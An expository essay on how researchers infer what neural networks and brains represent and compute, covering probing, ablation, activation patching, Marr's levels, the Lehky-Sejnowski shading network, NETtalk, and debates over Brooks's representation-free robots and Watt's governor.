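# Internal representations and computation in neural networks

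## Activations, weights and the meaning of representation

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the products, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, and outputs one number, called its activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer, listed in order as a vector, become the input to the next. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the outputs are close to the ones the designers want. The designers specify how the network learns, but they do not specify, and mostly do not know, the steps by which the trained network gets its answers.

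Researchers can record every activation in a neural network and search the recordings for information about the world. They often find some, such as the position of an edge in a picture or whether the subject of a sentence is singular. A pattern of activations that carries information about something is an internal representation. The computation is the series of steps by which the system turns inputs into outputs, including whatever later parts do with earlier activations. (Philosophers disagree about what justifies saying that a physical system computes one thing and not another.) Neuroscientists use the same two ideas when they record from brains, though they can record a much smaller share of the units. In both fields, the question is when a finding that a system represents X justifies the conclusion that it works by using X.

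### Two maps and a toy network

Any layer splits a network into two functions. The first, f, maps the input x to that layer's activations h, and the second, g, maps h to the output y, so the whole network is y = g(f(x)). The weights before the layer determine f, and those after it determine g.

Someone who records activations and looks for information in them is studying f alone. The data are pairs, each consisting of an input and the activation vector that it produced, and nothing downstream of the layer enters into them. So two networks that share f but differ in g will yield exactly the same findings, however differently they behave. (Neuroscientists draw a similar line between a unit's receptive field, the inputs that make it respond, and its projective field, the later units that it affects.)

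A hidden unit, meaning a unit between input and output, can encode information that the network doesn't use to compute its output. For example, a network might have inputs x1 and x2, hidden units h1 = x1 and h2 = x2, and output y = 2·h1 + 0·h2. The value of x2 can be read exactly from h2 for every input, but changing h2 never changes the output. On the input (3, 7), the output is 6, and it stays 6 if h2 is set to 0 or 1,000.

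Training shapes f and g together, so we can reasonably expect f to deliver mostly what g needs, which is a good part of why activations are worth reading. But a layer may also pass along information from the input that g doesn't use, simply because nothing in training removed it. The zero weight makes this easy to see in the toy network, but in a language model with billions of weights and dozens of layers after the one under study, nobody can tell by looking at the weights whether the information is used.

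### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property of the input from a layer's activations. Researchers use probes to test whether the property is decodable, that is, whether an outside observer could recover it from the activations. In the toy network, the probe for x2 has the weights (0, 1) and makes no errors. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a high score can mislead even about f. A flexible enough probe can succeed by fitting noise, and any probe may rely on something that merely correlates with the property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives a plausible example, in which a probe for grammatical category works mainly from the identity of the word. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). If it does nearly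 as well on those, the original score means little.

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It creates new uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016, *Principal component analysis*), and researchers use it to see along which directions a layer's activations vary most. Those need not be the directions that matter. Suppose that in the toy network x1 has a variance of 1 and x2, independently, has a variance of 99. The top principal component is then h2, which accounts for 99 per cent of the variance, so a plot of that component would show only the useless unit. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Representation biases* that many standard analyses treat variance as a stand-in for importance in this way.

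Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether two systems, such as a brain region and an artificial network, treat the same things as alike. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) introduced it in *Representational Similarity Analysis* because nobody knows which unit of a model should correspond to which recorded neuron. To avoid having to match them, the researcher presents the same stimuli to both systems, measures within each system how much the activations differ for every pair of stimuli, and correlates the two tables of differences. RSA also ignores g. If a second toy network has the same hidden units but the output 0·h1 + 2·h2, RSA will find the two networks identical, even though one doubles x1 and the other doubles x2.

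Ablation and activation patching involve g, because they change activations and then measure the output. Ablating a unit, or a direction in activation space, means removing it, typically by setting it to zero, to learn whether the behaviour depends on it. The equivalent in a brain is a lesion or a temporary inactivation. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) think it slightly more principled to substitute the unit's average activation, since zero has no special meaning to a network. Amnesic probing combines ablation with a probe. Researchers find the probe's direction w, then replace h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)·w, which removes the component the probe reads and leaves the rest of h unchanged. In the toy network w is (0, 1), so the formula turns (3, 7) into (3, 0), and the output stays at 6.

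If an ablation changes the output, that is good evidence that the network uses what was ablated, provided the ablation removed only what it was meant to. If the output doesn't change, the network may still use what was removed. Suppose that both hidden units carry x1, which is always positive, and that the output is twice the larger of the two. Zeroing either h1 or h2 alone doesn't change the output, yet the output depends entirely on the pair. This also happens in real models. Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" components that take over when a researcher disables the ones that normally do the job, and in one such study the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

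Activation patching tests which internal parts of a network carry the difference between two inputs. The researcher runs the network on both, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run's output shifts towards the first's. *PatchLens* (2026) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If a language model with one patched activation completes the Colosseum prompt with "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the landmark, or at least its city. Patching is more selective than ablation because the researcher chooses what differs between the prompts. As Heimersheim and Nanda note, patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead show which activations carry the language. In the toy network, copying h1 from a run on (5, 1) into the run on (3, 7) moves the output from 6 to 10, and copying h2 leaves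 it at 6.

The direction of the copy also matters. Copying an activation from a run that gives the right answer into one that gives the wrong answer tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the behaviour needs the activation. If a network needs two parts at once, restoring either part alone has no effect, but corrupting either one damages the behaviour.

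Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, applied probes, ablation and patching to networks that had learned their weights from data. The networks were small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, which use a mechanism called attention to draw information from earlier positions in a sequence. Their task was to close nested brackets in the right order. On the harder versions, with up to 40 kinds of bracket, a probe could estimate the depth of nesting from the activations (its estimates correlated with the true depth at 0.67), but ablating the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. Cutting the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for cutting a random link. Patching located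 the decisive step in the second layer's attention, since copying activations from a correct run had no effect just before that step and fully restored the behaviour just after it.

So a trained network can do roughly what the toy network does. The result is less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests, because further interventions on the signals that steer attention indicated that the depth and distance directions do help choose where attention goes. The ablations support only the weaker claim that the network can do without the decoded directions, not that it never uses them. The models also had only two layers, and the task depended on retrieving one item, which may favour a single decisive link over a computation that many parts share.

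### What it means to say how a system computes

Asking what a network computes can mean several different things. In his book *Vision* (1982), the computational neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation, using a cash register as his example. The first level describes what the machine does and why. A cash register adds because people expect a bill to meet four conditions, which together define addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the total, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. The second level, the algorithm, specifies a representation and a procedure, such as Arabic numerals added from the right, carrying when a sum exceeds 9. The third level, physical implementation, describes what carries out the procedure, such as transistors or a child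 with a pencil.

In Marr's scheme, representation belongs to the algorithmic level. He thought the choice of representation mattered because each one makes some information explicit and leaves other information in the background. For example, it is easy to see whether a number is a power of ten in Arabic numerals and whether it is a power of two in binary. But he thought the levels were only loosely coupled, with a wide choice at each, and he urged "extreme caution" in inferring algorithms from recordings of neurons, particularly before knowing what problem the system has to solve. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone.

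A variant of the toy network has h1 = x1 + x2, h2 = x2 as before, and y = 2·h1 − 2·h2. The x2 terms cancel, so this network also doubles x1 on every input. Its h2 is the same as the original's, so the same probe reads x2 from it perfectly. But zeroing h2 on the input (3, 7) changes the output from 6 to 20. Two networks can therefore solve the same problem and have the same content in h2, while only one of them needs h2 to compute its output.

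*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's levels of analysis to language models and shows that analysing the problem a model is trained to solve can explain a good deal about its behaviour without examining its internals. Developers first train these models to predict the next piece of text, so the models should do better when the right answer is a common string, even on tasks where its frequency ought to be irrelevant. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent of the time when it was 29. The paper classes activation patching as an implementation-level tool, like the recording methods of neuroscience. Researchers who use it usually want to know about the algorithm, so they need a further argument to get from the implementation to the algorithm.

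### Information, usable information, information in use

The word "representation" also has more than one meaning. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, doubted that even they could all agree on one definition. They described three notions that researchers already use.

In the most permissive sense, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something, meaning that the state depends statistically on that thing. Heart rate represents excitement in this sense, and every hidden layer represents the network's input. This definition is enough for a computer scientist studying the mathematical properties of activations, but it does not explain how a representation can be wrong. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image will reach left for an object on the right. Intuitively,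 their visual system misrepresents where the object is, yet their brain states carry just as much information about the object as before, only rearranged. The definition also does not determine which thing a state represents. A neuron that responds to an edge in an image also carries information about the boundary of an object and about a bit of texture, so by this definition it represents all of them.

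A stricter notion counts only information that the system could use, because it is relevant to the system's goals, is in a format that later parts could plausibly read, or both. The signals that leave the eye contain the identity of the object in view, but in a form too tangled for a simple decoder to extract. Later stages of the visual system make it linearly decodable. Linear probes and RSA rely on this stricter notion, since both assume that only certain formats are usable. The notion also allows for error. If the job of a brain region is to detect faces, then a face-like response to an electrical outlet is a mistake, whereas on the permissive notion the region would simply represent "a face or an outlet". However, the investigator has to choose the goal and the decoder, and two investigators who choose differently have no way of settling which choice is right. The state may also have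 no causal effect, so this notion supports at most an account of how the system might work.

Calling a state a representation in use means claiming that it affects later processing. The evidence for the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain, is that electrical stimulation produces face-like perceptions and that damage impairs face recognition but spares other visual abilities. With such evidence, researchers can explain how the system works and trace a particular error to the state that caused it. But causal tests are hard to do precisely in a brain, and showing that a state has effects does not show what it represents. Biologists have known for decades that a structure in the frog's brain drives the snap at prey, but they still debate whether its activity means "frog food" or "small moving object". The definition also excludes states that have no effect yet, such as the memory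 of a foreign phrase that someone learned without understanding it, which may one day help them learn the language.

In the original toy network, h1 is a representation under all three notions. The unit h2 carries information in a readable format, but the network does not use it. Whether h2 counts as usable depends on whether one can imagine a goal for which x2 would matter. Baker and colleagues decline to rank the notions, because each suits some kind of research. That seems right as long as people say which one they mean. In an informal poll at a 2024 neuroscience conference, some researchers said their published work relied on a more permissive notion than the one they use in their own thinking, and none reported the reverse.

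As a working rule, Lampinen and colleagues count a pattern of activity as a representation if researchers can reliably decode the expected content from it and if changing it alters behaviour in the expected way. The rule would exclude h2 in the original network and include it in the variant where the x2 terms cancel. It does not guarantee a complete account of the computation. Researchers generally choose what to intervene on with tools such as PCA, regression and clustering, so they do not test the causal role of information that those tools miss, even if the network uses it.

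## A network that measures curvature with units that look like edge detectors

In *Network model of shape-from-shading* (Lehky and Sejnowski, 1988), the computational neuroscientists Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski described a network that had learned its own weights, unlike the toy networks above, which were designed to make a point. Two years later, Sejnowski and the philosopher Patricia Churchland used it as a main example in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (Churchland and Sejnowski, 1990) to argue a similar point about the brain, that nobody can infer what a neuron is for from what makes it fire.

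In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that single neurons in the visual cortex of cats respond better to bars of light and to dark/light edges, at particular orientations, than to spots. Churchland and Sejnowski write that people "generally assumed, or at least widely hoped" that these neurons detect the boundaries of objects. Lehky and Sejnowski doubted this because boundaries take up little of a typical image, yet most cells in visual cortex prefer bars and edges. If all those cells exist to detect boundaries, only a small fraction of them carry useful information about any one image. The shaded and textured surfaces between the boundaries also partly activate these cells, and perhaps the brain uses that weaker activity for something.

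### Curvature from shading

The network's task was to work out a surface's curvature from a picture of its shading. At any point, a surface curves most in one direction and least in another, at right angles to the first. The curvatures in these two directions are called the principal curvatures. On a flat table top, both are zero. On a cylinder of radius r, they are 1/r around the cylinder and 0 along it.

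Curvature is hard to infer from shading because shading also depends on the light. Along a line across a gently curved matte surface, the brightness is roughly a − b·k·x, where x is the distance from the highest point, k is the curvature along the line, and a and b depend on the light and the material. The more the light comes from the side, the larger b is. A strongly curved surface lit nearly from above can therefore have the same brightness slope as a weakly curved one lit from the side, so a network has to combine several measurements to recover k.

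The version that Churchland and Sejnowski illustrate has three layers:

- 122 input units, in two hexagonal arrays of 61. They respond to a light spot on a darker surround or the reverse, like the cells that relay signals from the eye to the cortex.
- 12 hidden units, each connected to every input.
- 24 output units in a grid. The six columns stand for directions of curvature, and the four rows stand for the size and sign of the two principal curvatures, with two rows for each.

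Lehky and Sejnowski generated many images of elliptic paraboloids, which are smooth bowl or dome shapes, and used them to train the network by back-propagation. This procedure compares the network's output with the correct answer, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. They used back-propagation only as a design tool, to find out whether any network of this kind could do the task. The trained network extracted the principal curvatures and their direction regardless of the direction of the light. The 1990 paper gives no error rate, but the argument requires only that the network do the task reasonably well.

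The hidden units developed oriented receptive fields. They responded best to bars and edges, much as simple cells in the visual cortex do, although nothing in the design required it. When the researchers tested the output units with bars of light, those units behaved like a known class of cortical cell that stops responding when a bar gets too long. In a 1993 review of *The Computational Brain*, a book by Churchland and Sejnowski that also uses this example, the psychologist Bruce Bridgeman noted that the model had never been shown an edge.

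A unit that subtracts the brightness on its left from the brightness on its right measures the slope of brightness, which a network needs to estimate curvature. It gives a response of 1 to a sharp edge, with 0 on the left and 1 on the right, but only 0.2 to a gentle gradient from 0.4 to 0.6. Anyone who tests it with a range of stimuli will therefore find that it responds most strongly to edges, and may call it an edge detector.

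### From response to function

The faulty step is inferring that a cell's job is to detect edges because it responds best to edges. Churchland and Sejnowski call this the "receptive-field-to-function inference rule" and describe it as untenable.

That verdict is right about the rule as a deduction. The network also weakens the rule as a rule of thumb, but one network can't show by how much. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. If networks trained to find boundaries and networks trained to measure curvature both develop oriented units, discovering such units in a brain hardly helps to decide which task they serve. If curvature networks rarely developed them, the old inference would still be fairly strong. Lehky and Sejnowski showed that a curvature network can develop them, at least when it is small and its inputs already resemble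 those of the cortex.

Churchland and Sejnowski leave open whether simple cells measure curvature. They propose testing this by recording from the cortex while an animal looks at images of curved surfaces. They also leave open whether a cortical column of 200,000 neurons would represent and compute in the same way as a few hundred model units.

To fix this, they look at a unit's projective field as well as its receptive field. The projective field is where the unit's output goes and what effect it has there. This adds the first piece of g to the study of f.

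In the shading network, a hidden unit's projective field, the pattern of its outgoing weights, is a good guide to its function. A unit that informs the output about direction should have outgoing weights that differ from column to column of the output grid, and a unit that informs it about the amount of curvature should have weights that differ from row to row. The hidden units did fall into two types by their projective fields, a division that their responses to bars would not have revealed. Eight of the 12 mainly supplied the direction, and the other four supplied the signs and sizes of the principal curvatures. Among those four, Churchland and Sejnowski identified a convexity detector and two units that they called elongation filters.

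The philosopher Ron McClamrock gives a mechanical parallel in *Marr's Three Levels* (McClamrock, 1991). The same air valve in a carburettor is a choke if it sits above the fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them, so you cannot tell which it is by inspecting the valve alone.

The repair is much harder to carry out in a brain. A modeller can print out all the weights, but a physiologist has to infer a neuron's projective field indirectly, by studying the next stage of processing. The problem was still open sixteen years later, when *23 Problems in Systems Neuroscience* (van Hemmen and Sejnowski, 2006) included Sejnowski's chapter "What Are the Projective Fields of Cortical Neurons?"

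### NETtalk and its clusters

Perhaps a whole layer would be more informative than single units. Churchland and Sejnowski's other example, NETtalk, tests this idea. Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built the network, which learned to turn written English into speech sounds, and described it in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987).

The network takes seven letters at a time and must produce the sound, or phoneme, of the middle one, using the other six as context. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, one for each letter and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. These feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units. Most of the output units represent features of articulation, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate or where the tongue goes, and the rest represent stress and syllable boundaries. The network has 309 units and 18,629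 adjustable parameters, counting a threshold for each unit. Its answer is the phoneme whose feature code lies at the smallest angle to the output vector.

NETtalk was trained on 1,024 words of a child's recorded speech and got 95 per cent of phonemes right after 50 passes. Without more training, it got 78 per cent right on 439 further words from the same child, so it had learned something more general than a word list. This is hard in English, where the "a" is long in "brave" and "gave" but not in "have".

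To see how the hidden layer was organised, Sejnowski and Rosenberg took a version of the network trained on the 1,000 most common English words. For each of 79 letter-to-sound correspondences, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat", they averaged the hidden activations over all cases. They then grouped the resulting vectors, each with 80 numbers, by distance. Vowels separated completely from consonants. Among the vowels, correspondences with the same letter lay close together, while the consonants grouped more by sound, with /p/ and /b/ as neighbours.

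They then repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, and although some hidden units had roles that a person could describe, the researchers could not find units in different networks that had the same role. Yet the clusters were the same apart from details. They concluded that researchers should look for a network's stable properties in groups of units rather than in single units or connections.

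This is good evidence that the grouping doesn't depend on a particular training run. It is weaker evidence about how NETtalk pronounces words, partly because the grouping may come from the task's coding scheme. Paul Verschure made this objection in *Taking Connectionism Seriously* (Verschure, 1992). Sejnowski and Rosenberg chose articulatory features that already divide vowels from consonants. "Tensed" occurs in the codes of nine vowels and no consonants, and "voiced" in those of 21 consonants and one vowel. By Verschure's count, the features that code about 95 per cent of the vowels code only about 5 per cent of the consonants. The network had to produce sharply different outputs for the two classes, so we would expect its last layer before the output to keep them apart.

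The objection explains the main split, and probably the consonant groups too, since /p/ and /b/ differ in the output code only by voicing. It does not explain why the vowels group by letter, because letters belong to the input code. So the hidden layer reflects both the input and output codes, roughly as one would expect of a layer between them.

Even if the clusters did not depend on the coding scheme, they would not explain how the network turns letters into sounds. Averaging over every case of a correspondence discards the context that separates "gave" from "have", and the hidden layer helps the network use that context. A version with only direct connections from letters to features reached 82 per cent on the 1,000 common words, against 98 per cent for a version with 120 hidden units. A full account would have to explain how the hidden units produce this improvement.

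There is also no causal test of the clusters. Sejnowski and Rosenberg added random amounts to all the network's weights and found that its performance declined gradually. This shows that the network tolerates imprecise weights, but the damage did not target the vowel-consonant distinction. The network's errors do suggest that its output weights use the distinction. Early in training it produced one vowel for all vowels and one consonant for all consonants, and once well trained it seldom confused the two classes. A direct test would remove the direction that separates the two clusters and check whether the network starts to produce consonants in place of vowels.

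### The quarrel with Marr

Churchland and Sejnowski conclude from the two networks that researchers should give up Marr's three levels of explanation. They object to the scheme on two grounds.

One is independence, which, as they read Marr, means that a scientist can analyse the problem without knowing the algorithm, and the algorithm without knowing the hardware. But facts about the hardware can rule out some algorithms. People can recognise an object or answer a simple true-or-false question in about half a second, and a neuron needs about 5 milliseconds for each step, so the brain has time for only about 100 steps in sequence. A conventional program would need far more, which suggests that the brain's algorithm does many things at once. Knowledge of the brain may even change how researchers describe the problem it solves.

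The other reason is that the brain has many levels of organization, from molecules and membranes through cells, circuits and maps to whole systems. At each level, one can ask what a part contributes to the larger system. Since implementation has no single level, algorithm and task probably don't either. They place NETtalk at the level of whole brain systems and the shading network at the level of a small circuit, although similar algorithms specify both.

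The point about counting seems correct, and McClamrock shows how to accept it without discarding Marr. He treats the three levels as three kinds of question that one can ask at every scale: what the structure is and how it operates, what it contributes to the system around it, and how its basic parts work. How many scales a brain has is then an empirical question. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) defend the scheme similarly, arguing that each of Marr's perspectives contributes something distinct to our understanding of a mechanism. They think the computational perspective is needed to see how the mechanism functions in its wider environment and which computations that environment requires of it.

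The charge of independence fits Marr less well. He described the levels as loosely coupled, which allows the 100-step limit to rule out some algorithms while leaving many. The shading network also fits his warning against inferring algorithms from neural recordings. Lehky and Sejnowski know that the hidden units serve curvature because they set the task themselves. If a physiologist recorded from the same network without knowing its purpose, the recordings would suggest edge detection, and an account of the task, Marr's top level, would correct the mistake. The two sides are not far apart in practice. In course notes from 1987, *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, Sejnowski and Lehky had already recommended models constrained by neuronal data from below and by an analysis of the task from above.

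### When the next layer is also a mystery

The projective field explained the shading network's hidden units because they connect directly to outputs with known meanings. Lehky and Sejnowski trained each column of the output grid to represent a direction. In a network with many hidden layers, an early unit's outgoing weights lead to other hidden units. To know what the early unit contributes, one has to know what those later units do, and their receptive fields are no more reliable a guide to function than the early unit's own.

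The regress ends at the last layer, whose outputs have a known meaning, and one can in principle work backwards from there. But the number of routes grows quickly with the number of layers in between. If every layer has 80 units, a unit can influence a given output by 80 routes when one layer lies between them, 6,400 when there are two, and 512,000 when there are three.

Nonlinearity is a worse problem, because it can make the same connections do different things on different inputs. Let h be a unit with a value between 0 and 10, and let s be another signal that is either 0 or 1. The next layer has two units, k1 = max(0, h) and k2 = max(0, h − 10 + 10s), and the output is y = k1 − k2. The weights from h to k1 and k2 are always 1. If h = 3 and s = 0, then k1 is 3, k2 is 0 and the output is 3. If s = 1, both are 3 and the output is 0. So h determines the output when s = 0 and has no effect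 when s = 1, and its outgoing weights alone don't show this. The function of McClamrock's valve depends on which side of the fuel jets it is on, but the effect of h can change from one input to the next while its connections stay the same.

Churchland and Sejnowski were therefore right that the projective field is necessary for knowing a unit's function, but it is sufficient only in a shallow network with labelled outputs. In a deeper network, we need to know how the unit affects the network's output on particular inputs, and researchers now have methods for tracing such effects through language models. Ablation gives the total effect without tracing, but it also depends on the inputs. In the example, setting h to zero lowers the output by 3 when s = 0 and does not change it when s = 1. If the two cases are equally common, the average is 1.5, which is not the effect of h in either case.

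## Brooks's robots and the case against internal world models

A signal's effect can also depend on what the part receiving it is doing at that moment. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built robots in which many signals worked this way, and he argued that the robots had no representations in the usual sense. He designed the wiring himself, so how the robots worked is known, but people dispute whether the wiring amounts to representation and how intelligent such machines could become.

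Earlier mobile robots sensed their surroundings, built a two- or three-dimensional model of them, planned a path through the model and then moved. Brooks (1991) complained in *Intelligence Without Reason* that these robots were extremely slow, even in rooms specially prepared for them, and spent much of their computing time on perception and model-building.

### Allen, layer by layer

The alternative first ran on a robot called Allen. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes it module by module. Allen was about 17 inches wide and had a ring of twelve sonars. Each module was a finite state machine, a device that is always in one of a few states and changes state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. The modules ran independently and sent each other small messages over fixed wires. They had no shared memory, and each input line held only the latest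 message, so messages often got lost.

Brooks arranged the modules in layers. Each layer produced a complete behaviour, and he finished and tested the lower ones before adding the next.

The avoid layer keeps the robot from hitting things. Every second, one module turns the sonar readings into a list of distances in each direction. Another treats every detected object as pushing the robot away, with a force inversely proportional to the square of the distance, and adds up the pushes. If the total is large enough, a third module sends the motors a heading in the direction of the combined push. Meanwhile, a separate module sends a halt message if it detects anything straight ahead.

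The wander layer generates a new random heading every ten seconds or so. One of its modules combines that heading with the total force from the avoid layer and sends the result to the motors.

The explore layer starts when the robot has been idle for a few seconds. It looks for a corridor of free space and sends headings that point the robot towards the far end, estimating how far the robot has gone by adding up its wheel movements. Brooks meant this layer to use stereo cameras, but they were not ready, so the robot used a sonar-based corridor finder instead.

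Higher layers override lower ones in two ways. In suppression, a wire from the higher layer ends at a lower module's input, and any message on it replaces the normal input for a fixed time. In this way the wander layer's compromise replaces the avoid layer's command to flee. In inhibition, the wire ends at a module's output and blocks its messages without replacing them. The explore layer inhibits wandering while it looks for a corridor, because the robot has to stay where it is. The lower layers keep running, so if a higher layer produces nothing, the robot still moves away from obstacles.

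Suppose that only the avoid layer is running, a wall is 2 metres behind Allen, and a person walks up from the front. If an object at 1 metre pushes with a strength of 1, the person pushes with 0.25 at 2 metres, which the wall balances. The total is 0.75 when the person is 1 metre away and 3.75 at half a metre. Once the total passes the threshold, Allen turns and drives off. If the robot gets too close to the wall, it halts, and the next total sends it in another direction. Two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives. With all three layers running, Allen steers around the person and continues to its goal.

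Allen's control system contains only distances, a summed force and a heading, and none of these distinguishes a person from a filing cabinet. An onlooker might still say that Allen noticed someone and decided to move.

### A conclusion and a bolder hypothesis

Brooks wrote his best-known essay, *Intelligence without Representation*, in 1986 and 1987 and published it in 1991. Readers often treat its conclusion and its hypothesis as one claim. Brooks concludes that in very simple intelligence, explicit models of the world get in the way, and it is better to use the world as its own model. For example, a robot that needs to know where a wall is should measure again instead of consulting a stored description. He hypothesizes that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction" for building the "bulkiest parts" of intelligent systems in general.

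Allen is good evidence for the conclusion, at least in laboratories and machine rooms, but the hypothesis needs more support. Brooks defended it by arguing that evolution took much longer to perfect perception and movement than to perfect the reasoning that people usually call intelligence. That may show that perception and movement are harder, but not that animals manage them without models.

Brooks also had a reason for not calling the messages themselves representations. He thought the most anyone could say was that one process passed a number to another, and that the number could be interpreted only given the state of both. Allen's halt message, for example, stops the robot if it is driving forward and does nothing if it is standing still, and the module that sends it does so in either case. So knowing what triggers the message is not enough to interpret it, just as knowing a unit's receptive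 field is not enough without knowing its projective field. But a signal can depend on context and still have a meaning, as the word "here" does. Given the states of both modules, the halt message has a definite interpretation.

Brooks anticipated a related objection, that one could map the robot's complete state onto some description of the world and say that its numbers and wires encode that description implicitly. He declined to call this a representation because it differs from standard ones in too many ways, and he held that a central representation is something an observer attributes to the robot. He accepted that an outsider could decode something about the world from the robot's state, but denied that the robot worked by consulting a description.

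An observer could easily misjudge how Brooks's robot Herbert worked. Herbert wandered round offices, picked up soda cans and brought them back to where it had started. It kept no internal state for longer than three seconds, and its behaviour-producing modules did not communicate with one another. After the laser system lined the robot up with a can, the arm's modules detected that the wheels had stopped and started moving the arm, without any message from the laser system. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can. To get home, it followed rules such as turning left after going through a door southbound. It used one set of rules when its fingers were apart and another when they were holding a can.

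Herbert seemed to plan paths and build maps, but it did neither. Someone without the wiring diagram could find this out by intervening, but not by watching normal runs. If they took the can from Herbert halfway home, it should switch to its outbound rules and wander off, whereas a robot with a map and a fixed destination could still go home.

### What Brooks allowed

Brooks accepted some kinds of representation in robots, though many readers thought he rejected them all. In *Intelligence Without Reason* he called this criticism invalid. He rejected traditional AI's representation schemes and explicit representations of goals, but he allowed "partial models of the world" whose form depends on the task. The 1986 paper had already described map-making as crucial for a useful robot.

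His example was Toto, a robot built by Maja Matarić in his laboratory. Toto followed walls and detected landmarks. Each new landmark took up a free node in a network, and that node formed links to the nodes for neighbouring landmarks. To send the robot somewhere, a higher layer excited the node for the destination. The excitation spread along the links, adding up path length. When it reached the node for the robot's current position, it provided a recommended direction for the shortest route. As the robot moved, each node along the route supplied the next direction.

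Toto has a map and uses it to act. Brooks argued that no separate component uses or manipulates the map, because the nodes that store the layout also find the routes. In his view, such systems can have predictions, plans and goals, as long as none of these is central, symbolic or open to manipulation by a separate reasoner. This narrows his claim considerably, but he still rejected the suggestion that robots would need a hybrid of his approach and traditional reasoning.

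### Tasks that the present scene cannot settle

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied in the same journal issue as Brooks's essay. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) notes that Brooks's robots are full of wires whose messages vary with edges and other things in the environment. If that is enough for the messages to count as representations, Brooks accepts representations too. Kirsh therefore assumes that by "representations" Brooks means symbols that can be combined, and asks how far a creature can get without concepts.

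Kirsh thinks it can get surprisingly far. Someone doing a jigsaw can decide whether a piece fits by looking, since a correct placement never spoils a later one. A robot may be able to find doors by detecting two corners in the right arrangement. But this works only when the scene contains enough information to settle what to do. Kirsh lists five kinds of activity in which it often doesn't:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict
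- preparing for events beyond the reach of the senses
- using information that does not depend on one's own viewpoint, such as a recipe or advice
- solving problems, such as how much paper a parcel needs
- creative activity, including much of language

Making tea involves several of these. Pouring and stirring need only local control, but somebody must first work out how many cups the guests need. Brooks's side might object that consulting organised memory is too slow for most action, but Kirsh points out that speakers choose among dozens of words within hundreds of milliseconds.

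Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio generalized the limitation in *Doing Without Representing?* (1994). They called a problem "representation-hungry" if it involves things that are absent, non-existent or merely possible, as planning next year's holiday does, or if it requires treating alike things that have no simple physical property in common, as picking out the valuable items in a room does. Avoiding a chair meets neither condition.

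Degenaar and Myin (2014), in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, object that such tasks cannot settle the debate, because whether they require representations depends on whether more basic forms of cognition do. That seems fair if the question is what gives an internal state its content, but a simpler constraint remains. If two situations produce the same sensor readings but call for different actions, something else must differ between them, and the action must depend on it. The difference can lie in internal memory, as in Toto, or in something the robot keeps available to its sensors, like the separation of Herbert's fingers. Herbert needs no memory of having found a can because the can is still in its hand. A planner cannot keep next year's holiday available to its sensors, so it needs internal states that depend on the holiday in some way, whatever we call them.

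### The steam-engine governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder gave Brooks's side a second example, James Watt's steam-engine governor, in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). The governor is meant to keep the engine's speed constant as its load and steam pressure vary. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. As the spindle speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage closes the throttle valve. As it slows, they drop, and the valve opens. A computational governor could do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with the target, calculating a correction and adjusting the valve, but Watt's governor has none of these separate steps.

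At a steady speed, the arm angle θ satisfies cos θ = g/(l·Ω²), where Ω is the speed of the spindle, l is the length of the arms and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For arms half a metre long, the angle is about 38 degrees at 5 radians per second and about 57 degrees at 6, so the angle carries information about speed. Van Gelder argued that this correlation is not enough to make the angle a representation, and that it holds only when the system has settled. While the engine is speeding up or slowing down, the arms and the engine's speed affect each other at the same time. The equations describe this mutual influence fully, but he thought it was too subtle for the concept of representation to describe.

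William Bechtel disagreed in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), arguing that people who explain minds through such equations are wrong to think they have avoided internal stand-ins. He held that the angle of the arms stands in for the engine's speed, and the valve mechanism uses it to control the steam. In the blog post *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a longtime admirer of van Gelder's argument said they were partly persuaded.

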